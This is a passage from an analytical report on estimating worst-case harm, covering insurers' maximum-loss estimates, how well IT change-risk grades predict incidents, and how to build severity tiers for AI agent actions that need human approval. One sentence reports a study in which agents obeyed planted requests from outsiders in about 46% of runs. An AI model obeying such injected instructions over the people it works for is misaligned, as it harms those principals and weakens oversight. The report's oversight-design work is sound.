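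An estimator can also foresee the right accident and still underestimate the loss if the records undervalue the property. If a building is recorded at $10 million but would cost $15 million to rebuild, a correct forecast of 40% damage gives an estimated loss of $4 million, while the actual loss is $6 million.

Inaccurate replacement values seem to be a common problem. AIR investigated why some companies' modelled losses for Katrina differed from their actual losses, and found replacement values of questionable accuracy at about 90% of the companies it analysed, according to Insurance Post's *The final blow*. AIR had an interest in blaming its customers' data, and Clark's admission suggests that the models were also partly wrong. But values do go out of date. In Claims Journal's *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (2025), Clark remarks that new houses now come with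 three-car garages and five marble bathrooms. The same article quotes Swiss Re's research institute as saying that Katrina is not the worst case, since some hurricanes of the early 20th century would cost insurers well over $100 billion if they struck today.

The Italian hail losses had a similar cause. Many homeowners had put solar panels on their roofs with government help, and their insurers mostly didn't know. Reinsurers knew even less, since some insurers sent them no information about hail exposure. Schneidmiller also describes French insurers who based their first estimates for hailstorms in 2022 on a similar event in 2014 that had cost $1.4 billion. The 2022 storms eventually cost $5.5 billion. A grader has the same problem if it relies on an old label for a database, because a table that held 500 test records last year may hold customers' orders today.

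Other estimates leave out whole kinds of loss. Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform destroyed in 1988, shows how large these can be. Redmond's *Piper Alpha*, a paper by an insurance broker, puts the insured loss at roughly $1.47 billion, of which physical damage was $680 million. The rest included $275 million for interrupted business, $160 million for deaths and injuries, $100 million for removing the wreck and $87 million for redrilling wells. Redmond's items add up to $1.37 billion, so either the total or one of the items is off by $100 million. Either way, physical damage was only about half of the loss, so even an exact estimate of the platform's value would have missed the other half.

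The $680 million insured loss on Piper Alpha depended on the terms of the policies. Some covered the platform's value at the time, and others covered the cost of replacing it. Only one of the four owners had insured against business interruption, so the owners' losses were surely higher than the insured total. Redmond gives no maximum-loss estimate from before the disaster, and none seems to be public. Piper Alpha is therefore good evidence of what a narrow estimate would leave out, but it can't be counted as a case where the loss exceeded the estimate.

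Viggato (2019), writing for AIR, explains that the firm's modeled wildfire losses exclude the cost of mandatory evacuations, smoke damage outside the burned area and policies that promise to rebuild a house whatever the price. She argues that a fair comparison with actual losses should leave out the same things. This is a reasonable way to test the model, but an insurer still has to pay for excluded losses such as smoke damage.

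### One loss passing through many policies

An insurer that knows exactly what an offshore platform is worth can still underestimate its own loss, because one disaster may trigger several of its policies. This nearly ruined Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in the late 1980s. Bain's *Insurance Spirals and the Lloyd's Market* explains how insurers there reinsured one another, so a claim that one insurer passed on could come back to it through another.

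Bain gives an example with two insurers, A and B. Each agrees to bear the first $1 million of any loss and buys $9 million of cover above that from the other. A then has a $3 million claim:

1. A pays the $3 million, keeps $1 million of the loss and claims $2 million from B.
2. B pays A, keeps $1 million of the loss and claims the other $1 million back from A under its own reinsurance.
3. A has already borne its $1 million, so it passes the new claim straight back to B, which returns it to A.
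4. The same $1 million goes back and forth until A has used up its $9 million of cover. A then has to keep it.

Insurer A expected to lose $1 million but loses $2 million. Together, the two insurers have paid $20 million in gross claims on a $3 million loss.

The real market involved many more insurers, and some underwriters didn't understand what was happening. Claims from Piper Alpha reportedly came to about ten times the insured loss. According to an independent estimate published in 1986, Lloyd's would have borne 15.1% of the losses if a major US storm had struck in 1984. When Hurricane Hugo struck in 1989, its share was 36%. These reinsurance arrangements didn't increase the total damage, but they concentrated it on the insurers whose reinsurance ran out first. Bain calls it "PML failure" when an insurer's claims exceed its probable maximum loss.

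### Putting a price on exceeding the maximum

An insurer can charge for the possibility that a stated maximum is wrong. The usual way of pricing large properties, called exposure rating, starts from a curve that shows what share of expected losses falls below each percentage of the maximum possible loss. The curve reaches 100% at the maximum, so an insurer that uses it this way treats a larger loss as impossible.

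Parodi (2020), in *A Generalised Property Exposure Rating Framework*, points out that the contract states the insured value, but the maximum possible loss is only an informed estimate. He therefore allows some chance that a loss will exceed that estimate, and extends the exposure curve to the insured value or the estimated maximum, whichever is higher.

The warehouse from the previous section has an insured value of $100 million and a maximum foreseeable loss of $60 million, because the fire wall should hold. Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay any part of a loss above $60 million. The expected cost of that promise is zero on the usual curve. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a fire gets past the wall, and such fires exceed the estimate by an average of $20 million, the expected cost is $20,000 a year. With a 1 in 200 chance, it is $100,000 a year.

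Parodi also changes an assumption about smaller losses. Under the usual curve, a given percentage of damage is equally likely whatever the maximum loss, so a burst pipe should cause ten times the loss in a building with ten times the maximum. In practice, the repair may cost about the same in both buildings. Parodi combines losses that grow with the maximum and losses that don't, in proportions that depend on the maximum.

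His method lets the insurer account for the chance that an actual loss will exceed the estimate, but it doesn't supply that chance. To find it, the insurer needs the record that McGuinness asked for.

### How many losses a test would need

Suppose an insurer wants to show that at most 1% of losses exceed their estimates. If the true share is 1% or more, the chance that none of *n* independent losses exceeds its estimate is at most 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 299 losses (4.95%). The insurer can therefore make its claim with 95% confidence after 299 losses if none exceeds its estimate. If exactly one does, the insurer needs 473 losses in all.

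| Largest share of exceedances the insurer wants to claim | Losses needed, with no exceedance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An insurer with many small properties might record 299 fires fairly quickly, but most of them would be of little use for testing a maximum-loss estimate. If sprinklers put out a fire in ten minutes, the loss doesn't test an estimate that assumed the sprinklers wouldn't work. The losses also have to be independent. If a hurricane damages 299 houses and the insurer used the same model for all of them, that is closer to one test than to 299.

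Very large losses accumulate slowly. Marsh's *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry 1974–2025* covers 52 years of oil, gas and chemical accidents worldwide, and its latest edition adds only one new loss. At 100 losses in 52 years, collecting 299 would take about 155 years, and by then hardly any of the plants would be the same. Marsh's figures also exclude business interruption and liability, so they are not enough to test an estimate that includes them.

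In 1969, Hurley doubted that a 5% or 1% chance of a loss exceeding the estimated maximum would impress an experienced underwriter, because the chance of any large fire was even smaller. An insurer could accept a 1% limit, go decades without a large fire, and learn almost nothing about whether the limit was right.

It takes far fewer losses to show that estimates are bad than to show that they are good. If 1% of losses truly exceeded their estimates, two or more out of 20 would do so only about 1.7% of the time, so an insurer that saw two would have good reason to doubt its estimates. But if none of the 20 did, the true share could still be almost 14%. The 20 also have to include every loss in some period, because a sample of famous disasters would make even good estimates look bad.

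Very large losses are so rare that an insurer can't wait for them to confirm its estimates. It can check the assumptions behind an estimate much more often, by reappraising the building, testing the sprinkler valves and looking for holes in the fire wall. A company that uses AI agents can likewise check its record counts and backups before anything goes wrong.

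## How IT change managers grade changes, and how often the grades are right

IT departments can test their grades much faster than insurers can. A large bank may change its live systems more than 100,000 times a year, and it often learns within hours or days that a change has broken something. Several companies have compared their advance grades with the incidents that followed. Most grades assigned by people and fixed rules were poor predictors of which changes would cause harm, though gaps in the records make it hard to say how poor.

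### How a change gets its grade

A change is any addition, modification or removal in a live IT system, such as installing a security patch, replacing a router or releasing new code. Many companies follow ITIL, a collection of good practice for running IT services. Under ITIL, anyone who wants to make a change first files a change request, which typically describes the change, the systems it affects, the tests done so far and the plan to undo the change if something goes wrong.

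ITIL has three classes of change. A standard change is a routine one that the company has approved in advance, such as a monthly patch that always follows the same steps. An emergency change can't wait, perhaps because it will end an outage, so it gets a faster approval. Everything else is a normal change, which someone has to assess individually. Companies may also grade changes by size. Sauvé, Santos and colleagues, in *On the Risk Exposure and Priority Determination of Changes*, describe minor, significant and major changes, and say that the significant and major ones must go to a change advisory board, a group that can judge a change from both a technical and a business point of view.

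The Dutch bank ING has five stages, which Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Change*, describe:

1. A team logs the change with a detailed description.
2. The team notes which other teams and changes it depends on, and software calculates a risk score.
3. An approval group uses the score to help judge whether the change is ready. At least two reviewers have to approve it independently, and the product's owner has to accept the risk.
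4. The team makes the change within an agreed period.
5. The team checks the result, reverses the change if necessary, and records whether it succeeded, succeeded with problems, failed or never went ahead.

ING's score runs from 0 to 100 and combines likelihood with potential damage. The likelihood part is based on how many services the change affects, how complex it is and what incidents have happened before. The damage part is based on how easily the bank could recover, whether the system matters for financial reporting, and how much it needs confidentiality, accuracy and availability. A score of 0–33 is low, 34–59 is medium and 60 or more is high. ING keeps the exact rules and weights confidential. Because the two parts are combined into one number, a change that is likely to cause minor damage can get the same score as one with a small chance of causing a disaster.

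Other companies grade changes using a questionnaire that the requester fills in. At Royal Bank of Canada, people who understand the scoring can shape their answers to get a lower grade, according to *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026). About four approvers then look at each request, and a review takes 10 minutes on average.

### A year of changes at ING

Kapel and colleagues studied about 175,000 changes that ING completed between November 2022 and October 2023. They counted a change as harmful if it was recorded as the cause of an incident in the top two of five priority levels. About 2.4% of the changes, or roughly 4,000, were harmful by that definition. They then tested the existing risk score on about 30,000 changes from the last two months of that period, treating a score of 60 or more as a prediction of a serious incident.

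Only about 4% of the changes the score rated high caused a serious incident (a precision of 0.04), compared with about 2.4% for changes picked at random. The score's AUC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

The researchers also trained three models, HGBC, XGBoost and LightGBM, to predict incidents from the team, the system, the timing and the text of the request. Each model combines many small decision trees. The researchers used the first eight months of changes for training and the next two months to choose the score above which each model would flag a change.

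| Grader | Precision | "Weighted recall" | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ING's rules | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| HGBC | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| XGBoost | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| LightGBM | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Kapel and colleagues prefer LightGBM, partly because it has the highest weighted recall. They also say that ING's rules identified 56% of the relevant cases. Both conclusions depend on weighted recall, which has a misleading name.

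Unlike ordinary recall, weighted recall also includes the share of harmless changes that the grader correctly leaves alone. It weights the harmful and harmless shares by the number of changes in each group. If *h* of *N* changes are harmful and *s* are harmless:

weighted recall = (*h*/*N*) × (harmful changes flagged / *h*) + (*s*/*N*) × (harmless changes not flagged / *s*)

The *h* and *s* cancel, which leaves accuracy, the number of correct decisions divided by the number of changes. A grader that flagged nothing would score about 0.976, higher than any model in the table. The 0.56 means that ING's rules judged 56% of all changes correctly, not that they caught 56% of the harmful ones.

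The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many changes the rules rated high. If 2.4% of the 30,000 test changes were harmful, there were 720 harmful changes. An accuracy of 56% means 13,200 mistakes. To make that many, the rules must have rated between about 12,500 and 13,900 changes high, or 42–46% of the total, which is too many for a "high" grade to be much help to a reviewer.

With a precision of 0.04, the rules would have caught about 540 of the 720 harmful changes, or 75%. But an AUC of 0.55 suggests that they caught only slightly more than the 45% or so that random flagging would catch. These estimates are hard to reconcile, so the true recall is unclear. The test months may have had an unusual share of harmful changes, and the researchers also gave severe incidents extra weight in their evaluation.

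By the same arithmetic, LightGBM would have flagged about 2,100 changes and caught only about 40 of the 720 harmful ones, or 6%. XGBoost would have flagged about 2,900 and caught about 140. LightGBM probably ranked first mainly because it flagged so few changes, and it may have caught far fewer harmful ones than the rules it was meant to replace. XGBoost looks more promising because it has the highest AUC and precision, but 19 out of 20 of its flags would still be false alarms.

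Adding each team's past record raised LightGBM's precision to 0.04 but lowered its AUC to 0.60. The researchers could do this only for changes with a recorded product name, about half of the total.

### Why so many incidents come from "low-risk" changes

*Look Before You Leap!* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) reports that a "substantial percentage" of Walmart's major production problems came from planned changes marked low risk, though Walmart keeps the exact share confidential. The paper attributes this to experts often not looking at requests that the requester had marked low risk.

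Low-risk changes can cause most of the incidents even when the grades are good. Suppose a company grades 9,500 of its 10,000 changes as low-risk and the other 500 as high-risk, and 0.5% of the low-risk changes and 5% of the high-risk ones cause an incident. The low-risk changes then cause about 48 incidents and the high-risk ones 25, even though each high-risk change is ten times as likely to cause one, so judging the grades requires the incident rate for each grade.

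The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) collected such rates from a sample of financial firms. According to King, in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*, the regulator analysed more than a million changes from 2019. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the results:

| Type of change | Share that led to an incident |
|---|---|
| All changes | 1.6% |
| Major changes | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | 1.5% |

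A major change was therefore more than twice as likely as the average change to cause an incident, so the label has some predictive value. But major changes caused only about 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents, so a firm that reviewed only major changes would have missed the changes that caused the other 81% or so.

The rate for emergency changes is surprisingly low, given that people make them in a hurry. The FCA suggested that firms may be more aware of the risk and take more care. Such care complicates every comparison of grades with outcomes. A high grade is supposed to bring extra testing and review, and if that work prevents an incident, the grade will look like a false alarm. This could explain some of the poor precision at ING. Outright refusals can't explain much of it, because the approval boards in the FCA's sample approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed.

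Questionnaires seem to do no better at catching harmful changes. Arulpragasam and colleagues report that questionnaires at Royal Bank of Canada correctly identified only about 20% of the changes that went on to cause major incidents. They don't report how many harmless changes the questionnaires flagged. If that was also 20%, the questionnaires did no better than picking changes at random. A rate of only 2% would mean that they were quite selective and missed harmful changes mostly because the threshold for flagging was too high.

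### Models trained on past incidents

ING is one of several companies that have trained models to replace or supplement such grades. Gupta and colleagues built one for Walmart, and Arulpragasam and colleagues built one for Royal Bank of Canada. IBM developed another as a product for its customers. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) covers code changes at Amazon's Prime Video, and *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) covers those at Meta.

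| Company | Harmful share of changes in the data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 0.09% | 79% | about 0.8% |
| Meta | about 0.2% | 42% | about 0.8% |
| IBM | 2.1% | 82% | about 48% |
| Prime Video | 5% | 79% | 93% |
| Royal Bank of Canada | 17% | 63% | 55% |

The precision figures for Walmart, Meta and IBM were calculated from other numbers the companies published. Each company also defines harm differently, so the table doesn't rank the models, but it does show how strongly precision depends on the base rate.

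Walmart's model caught 79% of the risky changes and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the others. Only 540 of the 600,000 changes in the training data were risky. Walmart was running about 60,000 change requests a week through the system. At the same base rate, about 54 of those would be risky, and the model would flag about 5,500 changes, of which about 43 would be risky. Major problems per 10,000 changes fell by about 85% between January and July 2021, but there was no comparison group, so other improvements may explain some of the drop.

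The precision at Royal Bank of Canada is much higher because the researchers sampled the harmless changes, which made up only roughly 80% of their data. The bank had only about 183 changes that caused major incidents between January 2021 and June 2026, and the researchers used all of them. In the test set, the model flagged 22 of 35 harmful changes and 18 of 168 harmless ones.

If the bank makes 200,000 changes a year and 33 of them cause a major incident, the model would, at the same rates, flag about 21 harmful changes and 21,400 harmless ones. Only about one flag in a thousand would be right, despite the model's AUC of 0.87. A bank might still think it worth reviewing 11% of its changes more closely to catch 63% of the worst ones, but reviewers who expected half the flags to be right would soon stop taking them seriously.

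IBM used 227,700 change records from seven months. It counted a change as problematic if engineers couldn't deploy it or if it caused an incident during or after deployment. Some of these cases are mild, since a failed deployment may do no damage. One version of IBM's model caught 82% of the problematic changes. Another missed more of them, but 98% of the changes it flagged were problematic. The second version suits automatic deployment, where each alert delays a change until an engineer reviews it.

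### Prime Video's unusually good result

Prime Video has a strong reason to want accurate grades because it freezes all code changes during big live events such as football matches. Kurup and colleagues assembled 2,980 code changes, of which 149 had caused an incident, to match the roughly 5% of Prime Video's released changes that lead to a formal incident report. Their model used only features of the code change, such as its complexity and whether it broke style rules, and not who wrote it. It would have flagged about 127 changes, of which about 117 were harmful.

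The researchers also asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose language model, to classify the changes directly. Given a few labelled examples, it caught about as many harmful changes but flagged roughly 740 changes in total. Much stronger language models have come out since, so this gap may have narrowed.

The trained model's result is much better than those from the banks, but the model may not do as well in daily use. The 149 harmful changes came from 100 code reviews, and the researchers divided the data at random instead of testing on later changes, so closely related changes could end up in both the training and the test data. The harmful changes also came from the 40 software packages with the most code reviews linked to incidents. If the harmless ones came from packages with fewer such reviews, the model may partly have learned to tell the packages apart.

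But the same method did fairly well on open-source projects, with 69% precision and 88% recall. Complex code was a much better warning sign than a large number of changed lines. The researchers plan to run the model alongside live events without letting it affect decisions, which would be a much better test.

### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta accepts that few code changes cause serious faults and uses its model, the Diff Risk Score, mainly to rank changes by risk. The score estimates how likely a proposed change, which Meta calls a diff, is to cause a serious fault. Meta can then block the riskiest 5% at weekends, when fewer engineers are around, or the riskiest 50% at especially busy times such as Black Friday.

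Abreu and colleagues compared Meta's existing statistical model with a language model that they had trained further on past diffs:

| Share of diffs blocked | Serious faults caught by the existing model | Serious faults caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

Blocking 10% of diffs at random would catch about 10% of the faults, so the language model did four times as well. The improvement depended on training it on diffs labeled by whether they had caused faults. Without that training, it did worse than the simple statistical model, so a company with no incident records might not gain much from a language model.

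*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two diffs in a thousand cause an outage. At that rate, about 200 of 100,000 diffs would be harmful. Blocking the 10,000 rated riskiest would stop about 85 of the harmful diffs, but more than 99% of the blocked diffs would be harmless.

Engineers who know this have good reason to ignore a warning without an explanation. Liu and colleagues therefore highlight the parts of a diff that the model weights most heavily. The two top-ranked blocks contained the lines that caused an outage about 54% of the time, and engineers had to read only 26% of the changed lines.

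The score may have improved since 2024. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which flagging 10% of diffs catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Meta now also uses the score to help decide which low-risk diffs can skip human review.

### Likelihood instead of damage

Almost all of these scores predict whether a change will cause an incident, not how bad the incident will be. At Royal Bank of Canada, the model rates a change "high risk" if it puts the probability of a major incident at 90% or more. A change almost certain to shut down one internal service for a morning would therefore get a higher risk grade than one with a 5% chance of halting every payment. Severity affects the grade only by determining which incidents count as major.

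These results show that people and simple rules are bad at predicting which changes will fail. They are weak evidence about severity tiers for agents, because grading severity is easier. The grader can assume that the action goes wrong and work out what would happen next.

ING's poor result may come partly from testing damage ratings against the wrong outcome, which was whether a change led to an incident. Of the factors in the bank's rules, only the availability rating was among LightGBM's 15 most influential inputs. The confidentiality rating was never meant to predict incidents. Payroll data deserves a high confidentiality rating because a leak would do a lot of harm, even if changes to the payroll system hardly ever fail.

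Testing the damage grade alone would require comparing predicted with actual damage for the changes that failed. No published study seems to have done this. The closest is probably *Service Desk and Incident Impact Patterns Following ITIL Change Implementation* (Buhler, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2014), which used records from the Dutch bank Rabobank. The bank's change managers graded each change as a minor business change, a business change or a major business change. The researchers sorted the trend in incident numbers after each change into one of 13 patterns, such as a brief spike or a lasting rise, and checked whether the grade helped predict the pattern.

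The grade helped predict the pattern of incidents after a change, but higher grades didn't consistently point to worse patterns. Major changes were more likely than middle-grade ones to precede one unfavourable pattern, in which incidents settled at a higher level than before. But minor changes were also more likely than middle-grade ones to precede three unfavourable patterns and two favourable ones. The study counted incidents without measuring the damage from each, and other changes to the same service often overlapped, so we can't tell from it whether the bank's grades reflected severity.

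Damage can be estimated separately from likelihood, at least where contracts put a price on it. Sauvé and colleagues worked through four planned changes with a large IT provider in Brazil. An hour of downtime for a credit card payment service cost $9,000 before the agreed deadline and $12,000 after it, so a six-hour outage before the deadline would cost $54,000, however likely it was. They combined such prices with the uncertain length of the work to decide which changes were most urgent. They compared the results with managers' decisions rather than with later losses, so the study shows that such a calculation is feasible but not that it is accurate.

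### Incidents with no recorded cause

All these comparisons depend on knowing which change caused which incident, and companies often don't record that. Rabobank released six months of its records for a data-analysis competition in 2014. Van den Spiegel, Dieltjens and colleagues (2014), in *BPI Challenge 2014*, counted 46,606 incidents and found that staff had filled in the field for a related change in only 1.2% of them. Buhler and colleagues found more links in the other tables, but the total was still only 868 incidents, under 2%. They learned that technicians recorded a link only when it was obvious.

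Most of the other incidents may have been unrelated to any change. But if changes caused even 10% of the incidents, the related-change field missed almost nine in ten of those cases.

When the records don't link an incident to the change that caused it, finding the link afterwards is difficult, because a change to one system often breaks another. Among the 868 known cases, the incident record listed the same service as the change only 44% of the time and the same specific item only 18% of the time, so a search for incidents on the changed item would have missed most of them. The grades were not always reliable either. Van den Spiegel and colleagues found changes recorded as both emergency and regular.

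Missing links between incidents and changes may also distort how severe failed changes appear. In the FCA's sample, changes caused 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents but 24% of high-severity ones, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. The regulator took this to suggest that failed changes can do more harm than other causes. That may be right, but firms presumably also investigate severe incidents more thoroughly and so find the responsible change more often.

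The effect of missing links on a grader's measured performance depends on which links are missing. Suppose ING recorded only a random half of the harmful changes. The true precision of its rules would then be about 8% instead of 4%. The AUC would hardly change, because the unrecorded cases would make up only about 2.5% of the changes the study counted as harmless. Random gaps in the records could therefore explain much of the low precision but almost none of the low AUC.

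But the gaps are unlikely to be random. A technician looking for the cause of an outage may suspect a change rated high before one rated low, which would make the grades look better than they are. In an earlier study of ING, *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes*, Kapel, Cruz and colleagues (2024) called for a culture that values keeping proper records of incidents.

Some companies have tried to improve their records of which changes caused which incidents. IBM used the few incidents already linked to a change to train a method for finding other likely pairs. This gave it more cases to learn from, but some of the new pairs are bound to be wrong. Amazon requires engineers to write a report after an incident, explaining the root cause and linking to the code responsible. Kurup and colleagues used a language model to extract the links, and experts checked all of those from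 2024 by hand. These records are probably the most reliable in these studies, but there are few of them. The researchers started with 377 reports and ended up with 149 harmful changes.

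## Building a severity scale for agent actions

IT departments mostly grade changes by how likely they are to fail, so a company can't simply reuse those grades as a severity scale for agent actions. Whoever builds the scale has to decide which harms count, how many tiers to use, whether to define the tiers in words or quantities, and whether likelihood should affect the grade.

Some official advice is hard to follow without a severity scale. On 1 May 2026, cyber agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published their first joint guidance on agents (Crowell & Moring, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, 2026). The agencies want people to keep approving high-impact actions (Digital Watch, *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*), so a company first has to decide which actions are high-impact.

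### Which harms count

Financial loss is the easiest harm to grade, but a scale based only on money would miss many others. If an agent emails a patient's test results to a stranger, the clinic may lose no money, but the patient is seriously harmed.

Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, suggests measuring an action's stakes by the money at risk, the number of outsiders it affects and the company's exposure to regulators. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's official guidance, also considers the obligations an action creates. A sale or a contract may be hard to reverse because it binds the company.

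One way to put such different harms on the same scale is to give each its own column and describe every level of severity in that column. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, does this with ten kinds of harm and five levels. Its "severe" level starts at a financial loss of $100 million or a privacy breach affecting a million people. This implies that a breach is about as bad as losing $100 for each person affected. Any scale with several kinds of harm contains exchange rates like this, so it is worth calculating them and checking that they seem reasonable.

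These levels suit risks to whole societies. An agent's mistake could bankrupt a small company and still cost far less than $100 million, so a company needs much lower limits.

The grader also has to consider how bad the harm is and how many people or things it affects. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents, rates these separately as intensity and scale. A leaked password has the same intensity whether one person or a thousand people receive it, but the leak to a thousand has a larger scale. Rating them separately makes it harder to overlook a small harm to many people.

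### How many tiers

Published severity scales for agents have three to seven tiers. Owiredu-Ashley uses seven, from L0 to L6, but L1 is for harmful actions that a control blocked, and L6 is for chains of harmful actions that escalate. Someone grading a single action before it runs can't know whether either applies, so only five tiers are usable.

An extra tier helps only if reviewers would treat its actions differently. Krisper (2021) writes in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and suggests sometimes adding an even more extreme level to counteract this.

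The top tier can end up almost empty. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) graded 6,108 tools from L1 (safe) to L5 (critical). Three AI models voted on each tool, and people reviewed the larger disagreements. Only six tools got L5, while about 94% got L1 or L2. That may be right, since few tools can cause large-scale harm, but the models may also have underused the top grade.

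Numbering the tiers is harmless, but doing arithmetic with the numbers can mislead. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives tools that query internal data a weight of 0.5 and tools that make irreversible changes, such as wire transfers, a weight of 5. If a company added up the weights, ten query tools would count as much as one wire transfer tool. The paper therefore replaces the sum with a capped formula, but the cap doesn't explain why a wire transfer tool should count exactly ten times as much as a query tool. Krisper points out that the numbers on such a scale are only labels. They show the order of the tiers but not how far apart the tiers are.

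### Words or quantities

Most agent schemes describe their tiers in words. AWS lets an agent take "low-risk and reversible" actions alone, notifies an operator of medium-risk ones, and requires approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. A grader can't tell from these descriptions whether a $400 mistake is low-risk.

Companies of any size can use severity levels described in words, because a corner shop and a bank can both say "high stakes" and mean very different sums. Bahidika therefore lets each company set its own thresholds, as long as it documents them and auditors can check them. That is reasonable, but a grader can't apply a rule about transfers "above threshold" until someone sets the threshold.

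Even wording that sounds precise can be ambiguous. Krisper cites a car safety standard with one rank for situations that occur a few times a year and another for those that occur once a month or more. It is unclear whether six times a year is still "a few".

A fixed list of action types is easier to apply than a scale based on the size of the possible loss. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) puts payments and sent passwords in the top tier, messages and deletions in the middle, and reversible changes that stay with the user, such as drafts, at the bottom. Two people using this list should nearly always agree, but they would give a $4 payment the same grade as a $4 million one. A scale based on loss would grade those payments differently, though someone would have to estimate the loss.

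### How aviation separates severity from likelihood

In civil aviation, the severity of a possible failure can by itself determine how much scrutiny it gets. Engineers who follow the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), work out what each possible failure would do to the plane and the people in it, then put the failure in one of five classes.

The class determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously developers must build software that could cause it. Developers achieve that rigor by meeting objectives in a standard called DO-178C. The objective counts below come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

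| Class | Effect on passengers | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | 0 |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 1 in a billion | 71 |

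The matching software levels run from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect), according to SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells developers to meet every objective for their software's level.

Likelihood still matters in this system, but a low likelihood doesn't lower a failure's severity class. An engineer who thinks a catastrophic failure is extremely unlikely has to show that it is. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, so developers limit errors by working more rigorously where a malfunction would do more harm. This reasoning applies at least as well to agents, which may have to respond to any text that someone writes.

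A failure belongs in a class if it has any one of the effects listed for that class. A failure that leaves the pilots too overloaded to be relied on is hazardous even if no one gets hurt. The same rule suits agents. A mistake that exposes medical records should get a high grade even if it costs no money.

Moving from minor to major adds 36 objectives, while moving from hazardous to catastrophic adds only two. But that last step raises the number of objectives that require an independent check from 21 to 33, so the strictest class differs from the one below it mainly in how much of the checking must be independent.

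Aviation is a less useful model for grading quickly, because engineers classify failures while designing a plane. An agent's grader may have only seconds, and the possible harm changes with the values in each tool call.

### When a matrix ranks the smaller risk higher

Many companies combine severity and likelihood in a risk matrix, a grid that turns each pair of ratings into an overall risk level. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

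Suppose a company rates the chance that an agent's job will go wrong this year as high if it is above 50%, and the loss as high if it is above $500,000. In the matrix, a job is low-risk if both ratings are low, medium-risk if one is high, and high-risk if both are.

| Job | Chance of going wrong | Loss if it does | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating product listings | 60% | $150,000 | Medium | $90,000 |
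| Paying suppliers | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |

Paying suppliers has the larger expected loss but the lower rating. The matrix puts the two probabilities in different categories but both losses in the same one, so the $200,000 difference between the losses doesn't affect the rating.

Suppose the company's other jobs follow the same pattern, with $100,000 less damage for every extra 10 percentage points of likelihood. Every job rated medium-risk then has an expected loss below $125,000, while every job rated low-risk has an expected loss of at least $125,000. The company would do better choosing at random than following these ratings. Cox warns of such "worse-than-random" decisions when more frequent problems tend to be less severe.

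Agents probably make small slips more often than they cause disasters, but the evidence is mixed. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* measured how often agents obeyed planted requests from someone other than the task's author. Across 16 models, they obeyed in about 46% of runs when the action was reversible and 45% when it moved money or sent a credential.

A risk matrix can misrank two risks whenever one is rated medium and the other high or low, according to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that goes through Cox's proof. Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

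People who still use risk matrices reply that they are quick, easy to read and useful in workshops. Krisper, who wants to abandon them, acknowledges that people especially favour them when they have little data. Others reply that the real problem is badly defined categories. The UK's National Risk Register, by contrast, ties each likelihood category to a range of probabilities, with each range five times as high as the one before. Even Cox advised using matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgements involved, rather than abandoning them.

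Better definitions help people agree on a rating, but they wouldn't fix the example above, where every limit is already exact. JPT's *Risk management*, an oil-industry article that reviews 30 papers promoting matrices, likewise concludes that some flaws are correctable and others are more of a problem. Speed is an advantage of matrices, but a scale for severity alone is just as quick.

Rating severity alone avoids the errors that come from combining it with a likelihood rating. Some of Cox's objections still apply, because one severity tier can cover very different losses and graders can disagree about how to rate uncertain losses.

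Severity tiers also don't rank total losses. Krisper retells an example from Cox and his colleagues in which one fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. The first loses 52.5 pounds a week, but a US military standard would rate it a medium risk and the second a high one. A severity scale would also rank the second higher, because it grades each spill separately. Small harms from an agent can add up in the same way. Bahidika calls it "tier laundering" when several low-tier actions together produce a higher-tier outcome.

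### The same three actions under eight schemes

Suppose an agent is about to send a routine email to a customer, refund $400 to a customer's card, and delete a weekly meeting that eight colleagues attend. The calendar keeps no copy of deleted events, but someone could create the meeting again.

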